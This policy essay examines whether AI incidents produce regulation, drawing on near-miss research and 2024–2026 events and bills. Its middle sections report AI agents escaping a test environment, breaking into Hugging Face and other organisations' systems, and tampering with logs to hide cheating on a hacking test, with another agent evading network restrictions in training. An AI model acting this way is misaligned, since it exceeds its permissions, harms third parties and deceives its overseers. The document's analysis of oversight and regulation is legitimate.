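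Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. In *Close encounters*, an article for general readers, she suggests that a near miss changes how bad people expect a hazard's consequences to be more than how likely they think the hazard is. This would explain why publishing the odds may not be enough to correct the mistake. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) traced part of the effect to mood. People who read about a near miss that did no visible damage felt more optimistic in general and were less likely to take precautions against the next hurricane, but their basic willingness to take risks did not change.

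A study of a real flood scare found a similar effect. In late October and early November 2018, a storm caused floods and landslides across northern Italy, but the Seveso river, which often floods parts of Milan, stayed within its banks. In *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) had 241 people read about the river's history of flooding, and told a randomly chosen group that it had not overflowed this time. That group saw less risk, expected less damage and was less inclined to take precautions than the others. The effect appeared even among the 151 participants who lived in areas that flood.

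That experiment tested only the reassuring interpretation, because the text stressed the escape and came with a photograph of the dry riverbed. The researchers also recruited through neighbourhood Facebook groups, and 189 of the 241 participants were women, so the sample doesn't represent Milan.

Evidence on how people react outside experiments is weaker. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 people in Florida while the hurricane was approaching in 2019 and questioned 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Those 255 were less worried than they had been during the threat, as most people would be once it had passed. The study didn't measure their worry before the hurricane formed, so it can't show that the near miss made them complacent. Dillon also describes a 1998 study by Dow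 and Cutter of South Carolinians who had evacuated for a hurricane that hit North Carolina instead. That experience played only a minor role in their decisions about the next hurricane two months later.

Individuals also differ in how they interpret the same event, so one description of a near miss may calm some readers and alarm others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* tested a questionnaire measuring this tendency on 298 people and found that their scores predicted how they responded to such a description.

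Three Mile Island was a near miss for the public, and the industry presented it as a resilient one in which the containment had worked, but American support for nuclear power still fell. For several days, people had heard warnings of a possible explosion and seen families leaving the area, so most of them probably saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A near miss that the public learns about only from a company's report that its safeguards worked would presumably be less alarming.

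These experiments mostly measured private precautions, such as buying insurance or leaving home. Supporting a safety law differs because someone else, usually a company, pays most of the immediate cost. People might skip flood insurance after a near miss and still want stricter rules for oil rigs. Whether the near-miss effect extends to support for regulation is an open question.

*Citizens’ Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Focusing Events* (Lindholm, Carlson and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that compared people's emotional, bodily and cognitive reactions to four events. The events differed in whether the disaster was natural or man-made and in how strongly it met the criteria for a focusing event. The experiment had only 30 participants, and with 15 people on each side of a comparison, researchers can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard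 deviation or more. It also didn't measure whether people wanted a new law.

### Reactions to AI incidents

No published randomised experiment appears to have shown people an AI incident and then measured their support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI risk.

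The July script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants stopped seeing future dangers as implausible. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

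This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random or report how many took part. It also changed other parts of the script, for example replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. The August script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Nobody heard OpenAI's side on its own, so the sessions can't show how people would react to a company's assurance that it had contained the problem.

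In the July sessions, participants already supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The account of the attack made the danger more believable, but support for the policies had less room to grow. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, so the wording of a survey question could affect its result as much as an incident does.

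Other studies give indirect reasons to expect an incident to change opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. This is a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be quicker to call a technology dangerous. Warnings alone seem to have had little effect, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found no strong evidence that prominent statements about AI risk since the launch of ChatGPT had increased public interest in regulation. That fits the July focus groups.

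People can change their minds without an incident, at least briefly. At a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The people least familiar with the subject changed their views most. But the audience was unusual, since its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50 percent before the talk.

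Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI. A similar experiment on an AI incident would be feasible. One group would read nothing about the incident, another would read that the company involved had detected and contained it, and a third would read how it almost became much worse. If the near-miss effect extends to regulation, the group that read about containment would support regulation less than the group that read nothing. The researchers would also need to ask again some months later, since the polls on oil and nuclear power suggest that a change measured on the day may not last.

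### From opinions to votes

People may change their minds about a technology without demanding new laws. Most of these surveys measured whether people favoured a technology, not how much the issue mattered to them, and someone can oppose new reactors but choose a candidate based on taxes. They also did not record whether people who changed their minds wrote to a legislator, joined a campaign or gave money. An industry that loses some public support may lobby harder in response, which opinion polls don't measure.

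Lindholm's doctoral dissertation at Åbo Akademi University in Finland is a partial model for better research because it followed the same four events through citizens' reactions, media coverage and parliamentary debates. But debates don't always lead to legislation, and four events are too few to show whether strong public reactions regularly lead to more action in parliament.

Meyer and Schoen (2015) used several surveys and simulations to examine the link between opinion and votes in Germany after Fukushima. Supporters of Merkel's governing parties became particularly sceptical of nuclear power and were especially ready to believe that the government had really changed its policy. Meyer and Schoen argued that the change could not win the coalition votes but could prevent some losses. If so, a government can respond to public opinion before anyone has measured it. Merkel announced her moratorium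 on March 14, a week before WIN-Gallup's interviewers began work.

In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 percent of those who voted in an Italian referendum rejected the government's plans for new reactors. Opponents had collected the signatures for the referendum in 2010, so the accident changed the public mood just before a vote that was already coming. The result counted only if more than half the electorate voted, and about 55 percent did. Fukushima probably raised turnout, but so did other questions on the ballot, which concerned water services and a law that protected Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi from trial.

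Swiss voters decided later and more cautiously. In November 2016, 54 percent rejected a proposal to close the country's reactors on a fixed timetable. Six months later, 58 percent approved an energy law that banned new reactors but let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe.

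## AI incidents and the political response up to December 2026

AI systems have already done publicly visible harm, which provides some direct evidence of how legislators respond. Three kinds of incident have received the most attention. Teenagers have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. People have used image generators to make sexual pictures of women and children. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computer systems. The first two led to laws within two years. By early December 2026, the third had led to hearings, a pledge and many bills, but no federal statute.

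### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on Character.AI, a chatbot service. Few people outside his family connected his death with the service until his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August.

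These deaths don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because they happened one at a time in different places and the public learned of each one months later. The lawsuits partly made up for this. On the day of each filing, reporters had a named child, a parent willing to speak and passages from the conversations. The companies disputed responsibility, and the cause of any suicide is hard to prove, but the families could name the company they blamed.

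California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on "companion chatbots" in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is not a person if a user might think otherwise, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

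The law came nearly 20 months after Setzer's death and just under a year after Garcia's lawsuit. Measuring from the Raine family's lawsuit gives seven weeks, which is far too short because legislators had been working on the text since January. Garcia's case probably prompted the bill, and the Raine case may have helped it through the final votes.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He said it might amount to a ban on teenagers using companion chatbots at all. His objection may have been reasonable, but the bill that became law was also the cheaper one for companies, as Downs would have expected.

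Congress moved more slowly. CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills* reports that in late April 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let parents read their children's chat logs and set time limits. A House committee had approved a bill in March that would require companies to make certain disclosures to children. Both bills were still proposals more than two years after Setzer's death.

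### Sexual images and a law with a deadline

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation under its existing law on online platforms.

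This was much closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable group of people, and the public and officials saw it at the same time because it happened on a public network. Responsibility was clear because one company owned both the chatbot and the network.

European legislators also already had a bill they could amend. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the digital omnibus, a law mainly intended to delay parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI. The proposal did not ban such images, but the European Parliament and national governments added a ban in the spring of 2026. They had to finish the law by August 2, when the duties they wanted to delay would otherwise have applied. It entered into force in late July, about seven months after the images appeared, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026.

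American legislators had used a similar opportunity when they attached chemical disclosure rules to the bill renewing Superfund. In both cases, something other than the incident set the deadline. The European law added one prohibition and postponed many other duties. Companies wanted the delays, so they had little reason to hold up the law over a ban that most of them could easily accept.

The United States had acted earlier. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school made fake nude pictures of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry. She and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it without dissent and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, 19 months after the incident. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without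 their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Most states already punished publishing real images of this kind, so Congress was extending a familiar offence to AI-generated ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that about 700 agents took part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has reported four similar cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to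 Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The attack was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it injured nobody, and the victim was a company most Americans had never heard of. The public also learned of it in stages, after OpenAI had time to prepare its account. Anthropic's first disclosure, at the end of July, covered break-ins dating back to April. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents.

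The reporting laws would not have helped much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The European AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

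Painter testified that OpenAI's agents tried to hide how they had cheated on the test, partly by interfering with logs. Lawyers could argue either way about whether California's law covers that. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and the public learned of the July attack because the victim announced it and OpenAI admitted it.

### A shutdown bill in two days

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to slow or stop their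 systems, report incidents within 15 days and obey a shutdown order or pay up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company sells access to a system, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

The sponsors could act in two days because the idea was not new. California's legislature had passed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed the federal version the day it appeared. Senator Monroney's aviation bill had similarly appeared the day after a collision, with most of the work already done.

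The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and only systems that companies offer to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The flight-hours rule that followed the Colgan crash was similarly mismatched to that accident.

A second House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, followed on September 3. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wanted the federal standards institute, NIST, to write guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. The guidelines would cover keeping an inventory of agents, monitoring their actions and recording those actions in tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year to write them. They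 would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to comply.

Its supporters included Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products and might profit from the standards. The bill is modest and would probably be useful, but it mainly concerns businesses that deploy agents, whereas the July attack came from the developer.

### Measures that were already moving

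Several measures that people now associate with the July attack predate it. Padilla's chatbot law, SB 53 and New York's law on advanced models all date from 2025. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable," and it died after clearing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

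In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft federal law that would have suspended state AI rules for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the suspension. In July, after the attack, the two representatives introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the act would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk."

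California passed the most substantial laws after the attack. In early September Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will approve independent bodies to assess new models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither contains a kill switch, as LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, about 17 months before the attack. The attack may have made them easier to sign, but the usual legislative calendar would have brought them to the governor in September anyway.

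### A resignation and the September talks

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. LaCasse cites a Semafor report, based on people who knew of the negotiations, that his resignation was the main motive for a bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were working on. Those people thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the November elections.

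A resignation isn't a disaster, so it falls outside Birkland's definition, though it would fit Kingdon's looser idea of a symbol that catches on. The report is also surprising because earlier warnings by prominent people had done little to change public opinion. Senators may take insiders more seriously than voters do. The July attack may also have prepared senators to believe Coxon, much as a second air crash makes people reconsider the first. The anonymous sources may have simplified a longer story, since WLRN lists the measure as a revived bill, and Thune and Klobuchar had introduced one on testing high-risk AI in 2023.

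The senators were mainly concerned with risks other than hacking. Cruz said he wanted to address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and letting the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

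The talks went badly from there. On September 14, Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Thune said the same day that Congress could add guardrails without losing the AI race (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The House had one week of work left before the elections. Semafor's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window as "essentially shut" by September 16. That day, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for a narrower bill with a kill switch that companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and unlikely soon afterwards.

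By September 29 the negotiations were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). They had been the best hope for a law 19 days earlier. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the elections.

### Pauses and a pledge

The companies acted faster than Congress. On August 18 OpenAI announced it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On September 20 another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and by the end of the month it had reportedly shelved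 a model it had planned to release in October.

The pauses show that a developer can stop work within days, just as regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days in 2019. But public agencies decided when the aircraft could fly again, whereas OpenAI decided when to restart its own work. Outsiders could not easily check whether its new safeguards were good enough. The next incident came about three weeks after the large run resumed, though not necessarily in that run.

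Several companies also asked for regulation. OpenAI urged Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Three days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Birkland's account of issue containment does not fit these events well. The executives may be sincerely worried, and they may also prefer one national law that they help write over stricter laws in many states.

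Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

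After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies formed an institute to police themselves, with rivals and insurers taking part in the checks. The accord gives a company's rivals and insurers no such role. An outside auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody else has to see the result. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law. So the accord could become something like the nuclear institute, but it is much weaker now.

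### The hearing and the liability bill

The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on "rogue AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots." A security executive described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system helped the attacker try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Until the hearing, it had received far less attention than the attack on Hugging Face.

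Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that the Senate hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards, while Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their products do.

The following week Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the bill would extend the federal law against computer hacking to agents. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage would be liable. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

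Of the bills that followed the attack, this one seems to fit the attack best. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly claim not to know about that ability. The bill also needs no new agency. But courts decide liability after the harm and often take years, which is a minor problem for a stolen password but a serious one for a catastrophe. A company also can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

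Existing law may already cover part of this. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal statutes are hard to apply to agents because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the crime.

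### The case against new rules

The most developed criticism of the kill switch bill comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the system in the July attack "was directed to do something, and then did it," and found software weaknesses along the way. He thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise compete to be safer.

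His second argument is strong. The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI did not establish that its agents were responsible until a week later, so no official could have ordered a shutdown in time. A requirement that companies keep their own means of stopping a system would still have some value.

His first argument is less convincing. OpenAI did instruct the agents to look for ways to exploit software, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or spend days covering up their cheating. His warning about minimum standards is plausible in general, but airlines kept sharing data about near misses after Congress tightened safety rules, so rules and voluntary efforts can coexist.

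Other opponents are more concerned about China. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the September hearing that if the United States paused, China would not. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared that concern and said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its economy.

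Gallego is probably right that China would control what agents do within its borders, but it could still develop them quickly. The argument about China is mainly an objection to a pause. It is a much weaker objection to making companies report incidents or pay for damage, which would cost a careful company little.

Trump objected more broadly, calling the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had sought regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush AI legislation. At a G20 meeting in early September, Trump's officials urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

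Hawley, who wants more regulation, shares some of Trump's suspicion of the companies. MeriTalk reports that he objects that their proposals would exempt them from antitrust law, let them work together and let them help write the rules. Republicans who distrust the industry could therefore end up either for or against more regulation.

### Polls and the midterm elections

No pollster appears to have asked Americans the same question about AI shortly before and after the July attack. The focus groups of summer 2026 are the closest substitute. Older surveys suggest that opinion on AI had less room to shift than opinion on nuclear power had in 1979, because concern was already high. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and without any disaster, and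 was still 50 percent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

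That question combines two subjects, and data centres were probably the larger one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. That article reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

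The economy probably mattered more than either. CBS News (2026) read the result as a referendum on Trump and said prices and personal finances turned voters against his party. The elections are therefore weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face moved votes. They may still matter a lot for AI law, because a new majority can claim that a vague result supports a specific bill, as advocates do with a disaster.

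### The position in early December

| Measure | First step | Connection with the July attack | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California laws on AI assessors and auditors | Early 2025 | Older than the attack | Signed in September |
| Utah transparency bill | Early 2026 | Older than the attack | Died in the state senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June | Older, but introduced afterwards | Sponsors at odds over a rewrite |
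| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Sponsors cited it | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 3 | Sponsors cited it | Apparently no vote |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | September talks | Reportedly prompted mainly by a resignation | No agreed bill |
| White House accord | September 29 | Followed it and similar incidents | Signed, voluntary |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Early October | Sponsors cited attacks by AI agents | Apparently no vote |

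The outgoing Congress sits until January 3, 2027. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass his AI bill from the summer by then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Obernolte's bill would give the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

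The main dispute is over how far federal law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Lieu is also drafting a bill that would let states go further than the federal government. A similar dispute over state law held up oil spill legislation until the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

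Congress had a faster route for another kind of AI law, export controls on advanced chips. In November a scandal about the chip company Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset revived several existing bills to restrict these exports. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Johnson, who had warned against rushing AI safety legislation, backed export controls within weeks. The drafts were ready, Congress passes a defence bill every year, and the restrictions would help the United States compete with China.

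Democrats have not settled how to use their majority. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz as saying that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense." Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House have lobbied against a similar committee to protect their jurisdiction. Baumgartner and Jones would see competition among committees as a sign that the old group is losing control of a subject. That competition could also slow the first bill.

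Trump can still veto any bill. If every member votes, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, and Hawley has already sponsored a bill, but even with both of their votes, an override would need about nine more Republican senators.

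In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to respond quickly, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to establish the causes and inform Congress. It has none of the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, but it might help legislators get an account they trust sooner.

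### Comparing the three kinds of incident

| | Chatbots and teenagers | Sexual images | Break-ins by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Strong: named teenagers, with parents who campaigned | Strong: many women and girls, in public | Weak: companies, and no reported injuries |
| Clear blame | Partial: known companies, disputed cause | Strong in the case of Grok | Strong on who did it, disputed on what went wrong |
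| Ready remedy | Strong: warnings and crisis procedures | Strong: existing offences to extend | Partial: many drafts, little agreement |
| Law passed | California, October 2025 | United States, May 2025; European Union, July 2026 | No federal law |
| Lag | Nearly 20 months from the first death; about 12 from the lawsuit | About 19 months in the United States; about 7 in Europe | Nearly 5 months without a law |

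These scores involve judgement, and three cases can't show which condition matters most. The lack of a law after five months also proves little, because Congress took well over a year to pass one after both the Colgan crash and the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Cruz and Klobuchar's work allows a closer comparison, because they took up both intimate images and catastrophic risk in the same Congress and under the same president. Their bill on intimate images passed almost unanimously, but their talks on catastrophic risk stalled. For the bill, a teenage victim came to the Capitol, most states already recognised the offence, and Trump and large technology companies gave their support. For catastrophic risk, the senators had no victim to present, their proposal would have given the government power to block a product, and Trump thought the law unnecessary. Several of the companies it would have regulated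 were asking for a law, so industry opposition alone can't explain why the talks failed.

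## Whether an AI policy window would open early enough

Congress may yet pass a law in response to the break-ins of July 2026, but that law might do little about the most serious dangers. For a disaster to bring good regulation of advanced AI, four things have to happen. A visible failure has to occur while people can still correct or stop dangerous AI systems. Enough people have to see it as a sign of something worse. Governments have to choose a remedy that deals with the worse danger, and the remedy has to take effect in time.

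Each of these could be likely even if all four together are unlikely. With invented numbers, if each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 13 percent. There may be several incidents, though, and five independent ones with those odds would give about a 50 percent chance that at least one led to a useful law. The chance would be lower with real incidents because they wouldn't be independent. For example, a president who opposes regulation would block the response to several in a row.

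### Whether a visible failure would come first

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition of "warning shot" that requires a global catastrophe, which nothing in 2026 would meet. Most people in AI debates use the term more loosely, for an event that shows people that greater AI dangers are real without being an irrecoverable disaster itself. Under either definition, the important limit is the point of no return, after which people could no longer correct or stop dangerous AI systems.

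Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that no useful warning will come. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that building AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive would come from a much weaker system. They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They add that people may lose interest in weak escape attempts before a competent one succeeds.

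This argument assumes a system that plans consistently over a long period, judges its own chances accurately and loses little by waiting. The way companies build AI gives some reason to doubt all three assumptions. Companies retrain and replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might gain little by waiting, unless it expected its successor to share those aims. Models' abilities are also very uneven. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that is excellent at finding software flaws but has poor judgment might well overestimate itself and get caught.

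The break-ins of 2026 settle part of the disagreement, because AI agents failed in public and alarmed senators before anything irrecoverable happened. But those agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, and Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that weak systems would cause trouble. Nobody yet knows whether a system that people can still stop will fail seriously enough to convince those who are not yet worried. An AI that took over a data centre would probably convince many sceptics, but by then it might be too late. The size of the gap between a failure that would convince sceptics and one that people could not stop is also unknown.

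A disaster could also use up the time left to act. If someone made a severe pandemic with an AI system's help, governments would spend years dealing with it, while AI developers, who can do most of their work from home, might hardly slow down. Galanis and his co-authors modelled a similar crowding out for climate disasters. Overall, a visible failure before the point of no return looks likely, but one that is also convincing is much less certain.

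### Whether people would see a larger danger

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was bad users, so they must hurry to build better defences. Or they could say that the terrorist fooled the model because it wasn't clever enough, so models need to be cleverer. Either reply might persuade a legislator, and both would speed up AI development.

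People may not know that AI caused a disaster. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive care equipment began letting patients die. Hospitals would notice at different times and blame a power cut, a bad software update or their own staff. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation. Such an event would not meet Birkland's last condition, that everyone learns of it at about the same time.

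The kind of incident matters a good deal. The table gives a rough judgement of four that people in AI governance discuss.

| Incident | Would people feel it at once? | Would they blame AI? | Would they want limits on AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
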